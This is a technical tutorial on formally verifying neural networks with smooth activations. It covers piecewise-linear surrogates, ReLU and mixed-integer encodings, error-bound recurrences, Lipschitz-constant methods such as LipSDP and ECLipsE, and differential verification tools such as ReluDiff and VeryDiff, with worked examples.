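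### Tails and shifted lines

Tanh is almost flat far from zero, so one piece on each side can cover everything beyond some point. A horizontal line starting on the curve at z = 3 is wrong by at most 1 − tanh(3) = 0.005, however far it extends. Using 24 chords between −3 and 3 and a horizontal piece at each end (26 pieces in total) gives e ≤ 0.0061 for every real input. The neuron error then doesn't depend on the neuron's input range, which is needed only to discard pieces that the neuron can't reach.

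For GELU, the surrogate can be horizontal to the left of −3 and have slope 1 to the right of 3. If both pieces start on the curve, their error is at most 0.0041. Using the same 24 intervals between −3 and 3 gives e ≤ 0.0063 everywhere.

Shifting the lines can halve these errors. A chord of tanh to the right of zero lies below the curve, so its error is all on one side. If the surrogate is raised by 0.003 at every breakpoint to the right of zero, lowered by 0.003 at every breakpoint to the left, and left unchanged at zero, then e ≤ 0.0031 with the same 26 pieces. For a fixed error, shifting reduces the number of pieces needed by about 30 percent.

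Chords still have some advantages. They agree with the original activation at the breakpoints and keep the surrogate's values within the range of the curve. The sign of their error is also known wherever the curve bends only one way. Some specifications limit an error in only one direction. *On the Minimum Number of Linear Pieces Required to Approximate Nonlinear Functions* (2026) allows for this by treating the general problem of staying between given lower and upper curves with as few pieces as possible.

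### Turning the surrogate into a ReLU network

Some exact verifiers accept activations with several pieces. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) extends an exact verifier to functions such as hard tanh, which clips z to the interval from −1 to 1. Hard tanh is a poor surrogate for tanh, with an error of 0.238 at z = 1.

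Many other verifiers accept only ReLU, but any continuous piecewise-linear function is a weighted sum of ReLUs. Suppose ψ̂ has k pieces with slopes m₀, m₁, …, mₖ₋₁ from left to right, breakpoints z₁ < z₂ < … < zₖ₋₁, and the value y₁ at z₁. Schwartz and colleagues prove that

ψ̂(z) = y₁ − m₀ · ReLU(z₁ − z) + m₁ · ReLU(z − z₁) + Σ (mⱼ − mⱼ₋₁) · ReLU(z − zⱼ),

where the sum runs from j = 2 to k − 1. At z₁ every ReLU is zero, so both sides equal y₁. To the left of z₁, only the first ReLU is active, and the right-hand side has slope m₀. Between zⱼ and zⱼ₊₁, its slope is m₁ + (m₂ − m₁) + … + (mⱼ − mⱼ₋₁) = mⱼ. Both sides are continuous, agree at z₁ and have the same slope on every piece, so they are equal everywhere.

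For example, the surrogate that connects the points of tanh at 0, 1 and 2 with straight lines is 0.762 · ReLU(z) − 0.559 · ReLU(z − 1) on [0, 2]. At z = 1.5 this gives 1.143 − 0.280 = 0.863, as before.

Each smooth neuron becomes a group of ReLU neurons with the same incoming weights and different biases. The slope changes multiply the outgoing weights, and the constant y₁ goes into the next layer's biases. The 26-piece tanh needs 25 ReLUs because its left-hand slope is zero, so a layer of 100 tanh neurons becomes 2,500 ReLUs. Only 26 of the 2²⁵ combinations of phases for one neuron's 25 ReLUs can occur, because the ReLUs all receive the same z. A verifier that treats them as independent may spend time ruling out the other combinations.

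### What the pieces cost the solver

Many exact verifiers translate the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1. These binary variables record which piece each neuron is on, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with their number. Schwartz and colleagues use one for each ReLU. To encode t = ReLU(z − zⱼ), they introduce a binary variable w and four inequalities of this form:

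t ≥ z − zⱼ,  t ≥ 0,  t ≤ z − zⱼ + M(1 − w),  t ≤ Mw.

The inequalities force t = z − zⱼ when w is 1 and t = 0 when w is 0. The constant M must be at least the maximum of |z − zⱼ|, which can be nearly 2L for a range from −L to L if the breakpoint is close to one end. Schwartz and colleagues print L instead of M, which is enough only for a breakpoint at zero. If M is too small, the inequalities exclude values that the neuron can take, and the solver may report a false property as proved.

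The *Tutorials* describe an encoding without ReLUs. It gives each breakpoint, including the two ends of the range, a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. With these weights, z is the weighted average of the breakpoints, and ψ̂(z) is the weighted average of the surrogate's values at them. The result lies on the surrogate provided that only two neighbouring weights differ from zero. One way to enforce this is to use one binary variable per piece and require exactly one to be 1.

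A logarithmic encoding needs only log₂ k binary variables, rounded up. It numbers the pieces with a Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ in one bit. With four pieces, the codes are 00, 01, 11 and 10, and there are five weights, λ₀ to λ₄:

- If the first bit is 0, λ₃ and λ₄ must be zero. If it is 1, λ₀ and λ₁ must be zero.
- If the second bit is 0, λ₂ must be zero. If it is 1, λ₀ and λ₄ must be zero.

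The code 01 allows only λ₁ and λ₂, the weights at the two ends of the second piece, to be nonzero. Eight pieces need three binary variables, and the 26-piece tanh needs five instead of 26.

Li and colleagues use this encoding because their special-purpose hardware has room for few binary variables. On a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits, it used half as many binary variables as an encoding with one per piece and gave the same verification results. But ReLU has two pieces, so the logarithmic encoding uses one variable per neuron, the same as the four inequalities above. It saves variables over that common encoding only when there are more pieces. Fewer variables don't guarantee a faster proof, because a five-bit code still has to distinguish 26 cases. Rebennack and Kallrath argue that keeping the number of breakpoints low can still be crucial in large problems.

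### Mistakes that make e too small

The easiest mistake is to treat the largest error measured at sampled points as a bound. In the small example above, sampling underestimated the maximum error by only 0.0005, but a learned activation can have a narrow peak between samples. The correction for grid points removes the problem if the engineer can bound the slope or the second derivative.

A range that is too narrow is worse. Suppose an engineer runs the training data through the network, sees pre-activations between −2 and 2, and builds chords 0.25 apart on that interval. If some input in the specified region produces a pre-activation of 3, and the last chord is extended to cover it, the surrogate returns 1.055 where tanh(3) is 0.995. The error of 0.06 is about ten times the recorded e. If the solver instead treats −2 and 2 as hard limits, it excludes that input. Ranges must therefore come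 from a proof, and the program that computes them should round lower ends down and upper ends up.

Rounding the surrogate when writing it to a file also changes e. With breakpoints 0.25 apart, rounding the position and height of each tanh breakpoint to three decimals raises the bound from 0.0061 to about 0.0071. The same rounding can cause a much larger error in the ReLU form, because an error in one slope change affects everything to the right of its breakpoint. In the 26-piece tanh, 25 slope changes that are each wrong by 0.0005 can shift the value at z = 3 by 0.0375, about six times the original e. The effect is far smaller with ordinary 32-bit numbers, but calculating e from the numbers in the exported file is safest, since they define the network that the verifier reads.

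## Adding the neuron errors up to a bound on the output

The neuron error e measures the difference between an activation function and its replacement at the same input, but from the second hidden layer on, the surrogate's neurons receive inputs that contain errors from earlier layers. To find the output gap ε, the engineer follows these errors through the network one layer at a time.

### The error recurrence

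Take one neuron, with pre-activation z in f and ẑ in g. Comparing its two outputs in two steps, as before, gives

|ψ(z) − ψ̂(ẑ)| ≤ Λ|z − ẑ| + e,

where Λ is the steepest slope of ψ, in absolute value, over the pre-activation range. The first term is the error that the neuron inherits, and e is the error that it adds. Λ is 1 for tanh, 0.25 for sigmoid and 1.13 for GELU, or less if the range leaves out the steepest part of the curve.

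The inherited error comes from the previous layer. The bias drops out because it is the same in both networks. If the neuron's inputs differ by at most d₁ and d₂, and their weights are w₁ and w₂, the pre-activations differ by at most |w₁|d₁ + |w₂|d₂. For a whole layer, let the vector dᵢ hold a bound on the difference at each neuron's output. Schwartz and colleagues prove the recurrence

dᵢ = Λᵢ ⊙ (|Wᵢ| dᵢ₋₁) + eᵢ, with d₀ = 0,

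where |Wᵢ| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The output layer has no activation function, so after K hidden layers the gap is ε = |w| d_K, where w holds the output weights. Substituting each layer's bound into the next turns this into a weighted sum of all the neuron errors:

ε = Σ Sᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ, over every neuron j in every hidden layer i.

The weight Sᵢⱼ limits how much of that neuron's error can reach the output. It is the sum, over all paths from the neuron to the output, of the product of the absolute weights and steepest slopes along each path. For the last hidden layer, the values of S are |w|, and one backward pass gives the rest without listing the paths. At each layer, the pass multiplies each neuron's S by its Λ, then multiplies the resulting row vector by |Wᵢ| to get the values of S for the layer before. Schwartz and colleagues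 also use S to decide which neurons should get more pieces, which they treat as a knapsack problem.

### A two-layer example

Consider a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden layers of two tanh neurons, and no biases. Its weights are W₁ = [[1, −1], [0.5, 1]], W₂ = [[1, −0.5], [−1, 1]] and w = [1, 1], so it computes

h₁ = tanh(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = tanh(0.5x₁ + x₂),
k₁ = tanh(h₁ − 0.5h₂), k₂ = tanh(−h₁ + h₂),
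y = k₁ + k₂.

Interval arithmetic gives pre-activation ranges of ±2 and ±1.5 in the first layer and ±1.417 and ±1.869 in the second. Chords with breakpoints 0.25 apart from −2 to 2 therefore cover every neuron's range, with e = 0.0061. All four ranges contain zero, where tanh has slope 1, so Λ = 1 throughout.

1. Both networks receive the same x, so h₁ and h₂ each differ by at most e.
2. The pre-activation of k₁ differs by at most e + 0.5e = 1.5e, and that of k₂ by at most e + e = 2e.
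3. Each second-layer neuron adds its own error, so k₁ differs by at most 2.5e and k₂ by at most 3e.
4. The output differs by at most 5.5e, or about 0.034.

The backward pass gives the same total. The weights are 1 for k₁ and k₂, 2 for h₁ and 1.5 for h₂, which add up to 5.5. An error at h₁ counts twice as much as one at k₁ because it reaches the output through both second-layer neurons. The matrix W₁ affects the pre-activation ranges but doesn't amplify any error, since none exists before the first activation function.

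Sigmoid's steepest slope is 0.25, so using it in place of tanh would reduce the gap to 2.875e. Sigmoid's neuron error e is also smaller, at 0.0008, which would make the gap about 0.0023.

### How the bound grows with depth

The sum of the absolute weights entering a neuron limits how much the neuron can amplify errors. Suppose this row sum, multiplied by Λ, is at most r for every neuron. If every neuron error is e, the difference after k hidden layers is at most

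e(1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ⁻¹).

For r below 1, the total is at most e/(1 − r) at any network depth. At r = 1, it grows in proportion to depth, and for r above 1, it grows exponentially with depth.

| r | 2 hidden layers | 5 hidden layers | 10 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5e | 1.9e | 2.0e |
| 1 | 2e | 5e | 10e |
| 1.5 | 2.5e | 13e | 113e |
| 2 | 3e | 31e | 1,023e |

Wide layers usually have row sums well above 1. If a neuron has 100 incoming weights drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, their absolute values add up to about 8. With four hidden layers of these tanh neurons and output weights of the same size, the bound on the gap is about (8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096)e = 4,680e, which is 28.5 for e = 0.0061. But tanh stays between −1 and 1, so this network's output lies between about −8 and 8. Two outputs in that range can't differ by more than about 16, so the bound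 of 28.5 is vacuous.

Li and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for their staircases. They keep only the largest row sum in each layer, which makes the bound simpler and slightly looser. In the two-layer example, this gives 6e instead of 5.5e. They use the resulting constant, C, to calculate in advance how narrow the steps must be. If the correct label's true score leads by m at the worst input, steps narrower than m/(2C) guarantee a conclusive answer. Because C contains a product over the layers, the required width can shrink exponentially with depth.

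### Where the bound is loose

Schwartz and colleagues say their bound isn't guaranteed to be tight, and they attribute most of the slack to two steps. One step uses the steepest slope everywhere. At a pre-activation of 1.8, tanh has a slope of 0.10, so it passes on about a tenth of a small inherited error, but the recurrence passes on all of it.

The other step is removing the minus signs from the weights. In the example, h₁ enters k₁ with weight 1 and k₂ with weight −1. If h₁ is slightly too high in the surrogate, k₁ rises and k₂ falls, and where the two slopes are equal the changes cancel in y. The recurrence adds them instead, which is why h₁ has a weight of 2. (Differential verification keeps the signs by tracking the difference between matching neurons.)

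The bound also assumes that every neuron's error is largest at the same input, which can't happen in the example. The pre-activations of k₁ and k₂ add up to 0.5h₂, which never exceeds 0.453 in magnitude, so they can't both be near 0.66, where tanh bends most. If one is near 0.66 and the other near −0.66, the neurons' chord errors have opposite signs and partly cancel.

### Local slopes

The engineer already has a pre-activation range for each neuron, so the easiest improvement is to take Λ from that range instead of the whole curve. This changes nothing in the two-layer example, because every range contains zero. If k₁ and k₂ each had a bias of 3, their ranges would start at 1.583 and 1.131, and their steepest slopes would be 0.155 and 0.342. The gap would fall from 5.5e to 2.9e, which is about 0.018.

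Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) use this idea to estimate Lipschitz constants in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. Their algorithm bounds how fast each pre-activation can change and multiplies that rate by the radius of the input region to get a range. It then finds the activation function's slope limits over that range and uses them for the next layer. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope limits never make the final constant worse.

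However, their printed formula for tanh needs a correction. It gives the steepest slope over a range from a to b as 1 − tanh²(min(|a|, |b|)), which is right only if the range excludes zero. For the range of k₁, from −1.417 to 1.417, it gives 0.21 instead of 1. Using it in the two-layer example would give a gap of 2.5e, less than half the bound from the recurrence. The paper's experiments used ReLU, leaky ReLU and ELU, so this formula doesn't affect their results.

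### Lipschitz constants for the remaining layers

A tool that estimates Lipschitz constants usually reports one for the whole network, from input to output. The engineer instead needs a constant for the layers after each error, because the errors arise inside the network and the whole-network constant doesn't bound the gap they cause in the output.

To see how to use such constants, start with f and replace the activation functions one hidden layer at a time, from first to last, until the network is g. Replacing layer i changes each of its nᵢ outputs by at most e, so the vector of changes has a length of at most √nᵢ · e. If Lᵢ is a Lipschitz constant for the map from that layer's outputs to y, the replacement changes y by at most Lᵢ times this length. Adding up the replacements gives

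ε ≤ Σ Lᵢ √nᵢ eᵢ,

where eᵢ is the largest neuron error in layer i. The factor √nᵢ appears because the neuron errors limit each coordinate separately, whereas most of these tools measure the ordinary Euclidean length of a vector (the ℓ₂ norm). The ranges behind Lᵢ must cover the values that occur in the partly replaced networks as well as in f.

The simplest way to get Lᵢ is to multiply spectral norms. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and it accounts for the signs of the weights. It is 1.781 for W₂ in the two-layer example and √2 for the output weights. The first-layer errors then contribute 1.781 · √2 · √2 · e = 3.56e and the second-layer errors 2e, for a total of 5.56e, which is slightly worse than the 5.5e from the simple recurrence.

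In wide networks, however, the spectral norm can give a smaller bound. A 100-by-100 matrix with random weights of standard deviation 0.1 has a spectral norm of about 2, compared with absolute row sums of about 8. The factor √100 = 10 applies only once to each layer's errors, while the smaller norm applies at every later layer. For the network with four hidden layers, the bound on the gap is about 10 · (1 + 2 + 4 + 8)e = 150e, or 0.92, instead of 28.5.

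### LipSDP

Multiplying norms still assumes the worst case at every layer, in which the direction that one matrix stretches most is also the direction that the next one stretches most. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, a method that considers the layers together. The only thing it assumes about each activation function is that its slope stays between two limits.

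For tanh the limits are 0 and 1. Suppose two inputs to the remaining layers differ by Δh. Let qⱼ be the resulting change in the pre-activation of neuron j, and pⱼ the change in its output. Since pⱼ lies between 0 and qⱼ, the product pⱼ(qⱼ − pⱼ) is never negative. LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier tⱼ ≥ 0 and searches for the smallest ρ for which

ρ‖Δh‖² − (Δy)² − 2 Σ tⱼ pⱼ(qⱼ − pⱼ) ≥ 0

holds for all values of Δh and pⱼ. The sum is never negative, so the inequality implies (Δy)² ≤ ρ‖Δh‖², and √ρ is a Lipschitz constant. Finding the best multipliers is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix built from the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues.

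The two-layer example can be checked by hand. For the map from h₁ and h₂ to y, we use multipliers of 4/3 for k₁ and 1 for k₂, and ρ = 2. For any p₁ and p₂, the left-hand side then has a minimum of (5/9)p₁², which is never negative. The Lipschitz constant is therefore √2 = 1.414, whereas the spectral norms gave 2.518. The first-layer errors now contribute √2 · √2 · e = 2e, and the gap falls to 4e, or about 0.024. Most of the improvement comes from the opposite signs of h₁'s two weights.

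Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a more accurate version that couples pairs of neurons, and they reported that its results almost matched a lower bound on the true constant. But the coupled version isn't sound, because it assumes that (pᵢ − pⱼ)((qᵢ − qⱼ) − (pᵢ − pⱼ)) is never negative for two neurons i and j. The expression equals −1 if both pre-activations rise by 1 and one ReLU is active while the other stays at zero. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, note that because of a published counterexample, only the versions without coupling remain valid. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022), which splits the large matrix condition into smaller ones, has the same problem. According to Xu and Sivaranjani, its method is valid only with the coupling parameter set to zero.

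GELU's slope falls to −0.13, but Fazlyab and colleagues assume that slopes are never negative. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes LipSDP as treating activation functions as gradients of convex functions, which also rules out negative slopes. A tool that fixes the lower slope limit at zero would therefore give an unsound result for GELU. The argument still works if the engineer uses slope limits of −0.13 and 1.13, rounded outwards, and replaces pⱼ(qⱼ − pⱼ) with (pⱼ + 0.13qⱼ)(1.13qⱼ − pⱼ).

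### What the newer methods cost

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative method with a polynomial running time, but says that LipSDP and the methods derived from it still scale much worse than multiplying norms. For n hidden layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani give LipSDP's complexity as order n⁴m⁴. Their ECLipsE reduces this to order nm⁴ by solving one small problem per layer and passing forward a matrix that summarises the earlier layers. ECLipsE-Fast uses one multiplier per layer and calculates it from a formula, which reduces the complexity to order nm³. It took 15.6 seconds on a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons.

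*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) also works layer by layer, treating the network as a system that changes over time, and covers convolutional and pooling layers. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) compared these methods on networks with random weights. The constants below are for whole networks, and those in the last two rows apply only within distance 1 of a chosen input.

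| Method | Constant, 20 layers of 40 neurons | Time | Constant, 60 layers of 100 neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 5,187 | not reported | 4.9 × 10¹² | not reported |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 3.19 | 51 s | 5,743 | 962 s |
| Pauli and colleagues | 3.19 | 47 s | none | over 1 hour |
| ECLipsE | 10.6 | 23 s | 12,623 | 550 s |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 50.8 | 0.03 s | 2.4 × 10⁶ | 0.3 s |
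| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate | 0.17 | 32 s | 6,496 | 1,109 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, by formula | 42.8 | 0.3 s | 2.2 × 10⁶ | 2 s |

For the larger network, LipSDP ran on three processor cores, handling blocks of 10 layers separately and multiplying their constants. Local slopes improved the constant almost 19-fold on the smaller network, but on the larger one the local method gave a slightly worse constant than LipSDP. The benefit depends on how flat the network is near the chosen input and on the size of the region. On a network with 5 layers of 128 neurons, the most accurate local method gave 12.2 for a radius of 5, 1.6 for a radius of 0.2, and 0.235 for a radius of 0.0016. The last figure equals the size of the gradient at the centre, and no valid constant can be lower.

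Trained networks of moderate depth show smaller gains. Xu and Sivaranjani found that all the semidefinite methods they tested, including ECLipsE-Fast, gave very similar constants on four three-layer networks that classify handwritten digits. In the 2025 paper, using local constants instead of multiplying norms increased the radius within which a digit classifier's label provably stays the same by a factor of 6.14 on average, for a classifier with three hidden layers. For surrogates of this size, ECLipsE-Fast is a sensible first choice, and the slower methods are worth trying if the gap is still too large.

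A semidefinite solver works in floating-point arithmetic and can return multipliers that slightly violate the matrix condition. Xu and Sivaranjani test the condition after each solve and switch to the formula if the condition fails. A proof should include the same test in exact or outward-rounded arithmetic, and running this test is much easier than finding the multipliers.

### When the simple bound is good enough

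The recurrence takes a fraction of a second, so it makes sense to run it first and compare ε with the slack in the specification. In the two-layer example, the output lies between about −1.84 and 1.84. A gap of 0.034 is less than 1 percent of that interval, so a tighter constant isn't needed unless the specification is almost violated. The same is often true of small controllers with one or two hidden layers, and of sigmoid networks, whose low slope counteracts large weights.

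If ε is too large by a modest factor, adding pieces may take less work than improving the constants. Using four times as many pieces reduces the gap by a factor of 16. For the network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons, reducing the gap to 0.01 with the simple recurrence requires an e of about 0.000002, or roughly 800 unequally spaced chords per neuron for pre-activations between −4 and 4. With spectral norms, it requires about 140 chords per neuron. Both are too many for an exact solver to be practical on 400 neurons.

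The engineer can also keep the bound from growing without limit. If a neuron's output stays within a known interval in both networks, the two outputs can differ by at most the interval's width, so the engineer can replace any larger entry in dᵢ with that width. When many entries are replaced this way, the recurrence no longer measures how similar the networks are and reflects only that both have bounded outputs.

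The surrogate can be accurate even when the bound is vacuous. In the transformer that Wang measured, errors grew less than threefold over 12 layers, while a row sum of only 2 would allow a 4,095-fold increase. The weights Sᵢⱼ from a vacuous bound can also be useful for distributing pieces, because that only requires ranking the neurons roughly correctly.

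## Differential verification: bounding the gap by tracking matching neurons together

The recurrence in the previous section overestimates the gap partly because it ignores the sign of each difference. Differential verification also analyzes the two networks together, but it keeps more information about how matching neurons differ. Researchers developed it to compare a trained network with a compressed copy, and with one extra rule it can also compare a smooth network with its surrogate.

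### Why subtracting two output ranges fails

An ordinary verifier can bound the gap between f and g by bounding their outputs separately and subtracting the ranges. In the two-layer tanh network from the previous section, interval arithmetic puts both outputs between −1.84 and 1.84. Subtraction has to allow for f being at the top of its range while g is at the bottom, so it gives a bound of 3.69 on the gap, about 110 times the 0.034 from the recurrence. A more accurate surrogate doesn't help, since the bound would still be 3.69 if g were an exact copy of f and the true gap were zero.

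Subtracting the two networks' output ranges doesn't account for both networks receiving the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with the functions 2.1x and 2x for x between −1 and 1. They never differ by more than 0.1, but subtracting their ranges gives a bound of 4.1. Keeping x as a symbol solves the problem here, because 2.1x − 2x = 0.1x, but the problem returns with activation functions. When a ReLU neuron may be on either side of its breakpoint, many tools replace its output with a range of plain numbers, which loses the link to x.

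To test existing tools, Paulsen and colleagues joined two identical ReLU networks into a single network that outputs their difference. They then used two verifiers to try to prove that this difference stays close to zero. DeepPoly couldn't prove it in any amount of time, and ReluVal timed out after several hours. The team's own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

### Tracking the differences layer by layer

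ReluDiff compares two ReLU networks that have the same layers but different weights. It pairs each neuron with the one in the same position in the other network, then works from input to output:

1. Both networks receive the same input, so every difference starts at zero.
2. For each pair of neurons, the tool computes an interval for the difference between their pre-activations. Suppose an incoming weight is w in one network and w′ in the other, and it multiplies the values h and h′, which differ by d = h′ − h. Its contribution to the difference is w′h′ − wh = w′d + (w′ − w)h. The first term passes on the difference from the previous layer, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight.
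3. The tool works out how the activation function changes this interval, which gives an interval for the difference between the two neurons' outputs.
4. The interval at the last layer bounds the gap.

ReluDiff also computes an ordinary range for every neuron, because steps 2 and 3 need it. For ReLU, step 3 has nine cases, since each of the two neurons can be always active, always inactive or able to switch. If both are always active, the difference passes through unchanged, and if both are always inactive, it becomes zero. If both can switch, ReluDiff uses the fact that ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so a difference between 0 and 1.1 stays between 0 and 1.1, however widely the pre-activations vary.

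When the networks are identical, w′ − w is zero everywhere, every difference interval is [0, 0], and one pass completes the proof. Paulsen and colleagues also give an example where both networks have two hidden layers and the second uses the first's weights rounded to whole numbers. Subtracting the networks' output ranges bounds the difference between −25.76 and 22.93, while one pass of ReluDiff bounds it between −0.53 and 6.81.

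The networks f and g share their weights too, so the second term in step 2 disappears. Step 3 needs a new rule, because the two neurons in each pair have different activation functions.

### A rule for two different activation functions

Let z be the pre-activation in f and ẑ the one in g. As in the recurrence, the difference between their outputs is the inherited part, ψ(z) − ψ(ẑ), plus an error of at most e in either direction. By the mean value theorem, the inherited part equals m · (z − ẑ), where m is the slope of ψ at some point between z and ẑ. Let λ be the least slope of ψ over the pre-activation range and Λ the greatest, counting downward slopes as negative. Then m lies between λ and Λ. Adding the neuron error gives

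ψ(z) − ψ̂(ẑ) ∈ [λ, Λ] · (z − ẑ) + [−e, e].

Again, both z and ẑ must lie in the range. If both networks use ReLU, e is 0 and the slopes lie between 0 and 1, which gives the fact ReluDiff relies on. For GELU, λ can be as low as −0.13, so a difference can change sign.

The rule bounds the output difference within [−5.5e, 5.5e] over the whole input region of the two-layer example, the same as the recurrence does. Plain intervals give no improvement here because they are all symmetric about zero.

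On a smaller region, the signs of the differences can tighten the bound. Take x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and −0.5. The pre-activation of h₁ is then positive, where chords of tanh lie below the curve, so the difference at h₁ lies in [0, e]. The pre-activation of h₂ is never positive, so the difference at h₂ lies in [−e, 0]. The pre-activation difference is therefore in [0, 1.5e] for k₁ and in [−2e, 0] for k₂. The steepest slope at either neuron is 0.588, so the difference at k₁ lies in [0, 1.88e] and the difference at k₂ in [−2.18e, 0]. These have opposite signs, so the output differs by at most 2.18e, or 0.013. The recurrence with the same local slopes would give a bound of 4.06e.

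### Letting errors cancel

Intervals can't represent that an error at h₁ pushes k₁ and k₂ in opposite directions. To capture this, the analysis has to track the source of each error.

Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NEURODIFF*, do this by keeping the bounds on each difference as formulas in the network's inputs. Suppose the pre-activation difference Δ of two ReLU neurons lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. ReluDiff then generally replaces the output difference with fixed numbers. NeuroDiff puts it between two sloping lines:

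(Δ − u) · (−l)/(u − l) ≤ output difference ≤ (Δ − l) · u/(u − l).

If l = −D and u = D, the lines are (Δ − D)/2 and (Δ + D)/2. The outgoing difference is therefore Δ/2 plus an unknown term of size at most D/2. The Δ/2 term is still tracked as a formula, so it may cancel in a later layer.

NeuroDiff also introduces new variables for the output differences of some hidden neurons. If the same variable reaches the output by two routes with opposite signs, its contributions partly cancel. On the paper's small example, subtracting ranges bounds the difference between −21.83 and 21.12, and ReluDiff bounds it between −3.11 and 2.56. The sloping lines narrow this to between −1.97 and 1.42, and adding one new variable narrows it further to between −1.65 and 1.18.

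More variables make the matrix multiplications larger. In NeuroDiff, adding a variable also replaces any earlier variables in its formula with their bounds, so adding one late in the network can prevent terms from cancelling. NeuroDiff therefore limits the number of variables and prioritizes the earliest layers, because errors introduced there can grow the most.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of all the errors in a uniform way. It is the set of points that a centre c and a matrix G produce through the formula c + Gs, where every entry of the vector s can take any value between −1 and 1. Each coordinate has the form

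c + g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … + gₙsₙ,

so its range is c ± (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Two coordinates that contain the same symbol sᵢ vary together. Multiplying by a weight matrix and adding a bias turns a zonotope into another zonotope with no loss of accuracy. A curved or bent activation function doesn't, so the analysis approximates it with a straight line and adds a new symbol for the error.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that propagates three zonotopes through the layers, one for each network and one for the difference between them. All three use the same symbols. Once each of two ReLU neurons has its own approximation, their new difference is an exact linear formula in these symbols in six of the nine cases. The other three cases need an extra symbol.

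Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, illustrate the benefit of the third zonotope, the difference zonotope, with two copies of a network that has one switching neuron. Each copy has its own symbol for the error at that neuron, so subtracting their separate zonotopes gives a difference between −1 and 1. (The example uses an error term twice as large as necessary; the tight one would give −0.5 to 0.5.) The difference zonotope gives exactly zero.

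The same approach works for tanh with the rule derived above. Write μ for the midpoint of the slope interval and ρ for half its width, and let D be the largest possible size of z − ẑ. Since m differs from μ by at most ρ,

ψ(z) − ψ̂(ẑ) = μ · (z − ẑ) + (ρD + e) · s, with s between −1 and 1.

The first term keeps its old symbols, and the second introduces a new one. For the two-layer example, over the whole input region:

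1. The differences at h₁ and h₂ are es₁ and es₂.
2. The pre-activation difference is es₁ − 0.5es₂ for k₁, with D = 1.5e, and −es₁ + es₂ for k₂, with D = 2e.
3. The slope at k₁ lies between 0.210 and 1, so μ = 0.605 and ρ = 0.395. The difference at k₁ is 0.605es₁ − 0.302es₂ + 1.593es₃.
4. The slope at k₂ lies between 0.091 and 1, so μ = 0.545 and ρ = 0.455. The difference at k₂ is −0.545es₁ + 0.545es₂ + 1.909es₄.
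5. Adding the two gives 0.059es₁ + 0.243es₂ + 1.593es₃ + 1.909es₄.

The absolute values of the coefficients sum to 3.80e, or 0.023, compared with 0.034 from the recurrence and 0.024 from LipSDP. The two second-layer neurons themselves contribute 2e, which remains however inherited errors are handled. The inherited part falls from 3.5e to 1.8e, mostly because the two effects of s₁ nearly cancel.

### Splitting the input region

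If the gap is too large, the tools cut the input region into smaller boxes and analyse each one separately. The gap for the whole region is the largest gap in any box. In a smaller box, fewer ReLU neurons can switch, and a smooth activation has a narrower slope interval.

ReluDiff chooses which input to cut by estimating how strongly each one affects the difference between the networks. It computes bounds on the gradients of both networks, subtracts them, and multiplies the result for each input by the width of that input's interval. It then halves the interval with the largest product. Cutting an input that strongly affects both outputs but hardly affects their difference would achieve little. On one ACAS Xu property, ReluVal checked more than 66 million boxes, and ReluDiff about 66,000.

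Splitting helps less in the tanh example. Cutting the region into four quadrants reduces the gap only from 3.80e to 3.76e, because the slopes at k₁ and k₂ still reach 1 in every quadrant. Sixteen equal boxes bring it to 3.50e, or 0.021. The 2e from the last layer remains unless the engineer also recalculates e for each box. (Using the known signs of the chord errors would lower these figures further, as it did for the single box above.)

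By contrast, halving the distance between breakpoints divides e by four and reduces the gap to about 0.006 without any splitting. This option is open to someone who builds the surrogate, unlike someone comparing a network with a fixed compressed copy. It therefore makes sense to try adding pieces before adding boxes, as long as the exact solver can handle the extra pieces.

### What the tools have proved

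ReluDiff and NeuroDiff were tested on 49 ReLU networks: 45 from ACAS Xu with 300 neurons each, three that classify handwritten digits, and one that recognises human activities from phone sensors. Each test compared a network with a copy whose weights had been shortened from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Teuber and colleagues compared networks with pruned copies, which had some connections or neurons removed.

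| Comparison | Proved | Best rival | Speed compared with that rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReluDiff, 842 problems | 745 | ReluVal, 413 | often 10 to 100 times faster |
| NeuroDiff, 143 ACAS Xu problems, gap below 0.01 | 138 | improved ReluDiff, 91 | 0.7 to 5,674 times as fast, depending on the property |
| VeryDiff, pruned ACAS Xu networks | 150 | α,β-CROWN, 121 | median 15 times faster |
| VeryDiff, pruned digit classifiers | 352 | α,β-CROWN, 175 | median 517 times faster |
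| VeryDiff, ACAS Xu, separate test | 169 | NeuroDiff, 121 | median 43 times faster |
| VeryDiff, digit classifiers, separate test | 457 | NeuroDiff, 410 | median 4.5 times faster |

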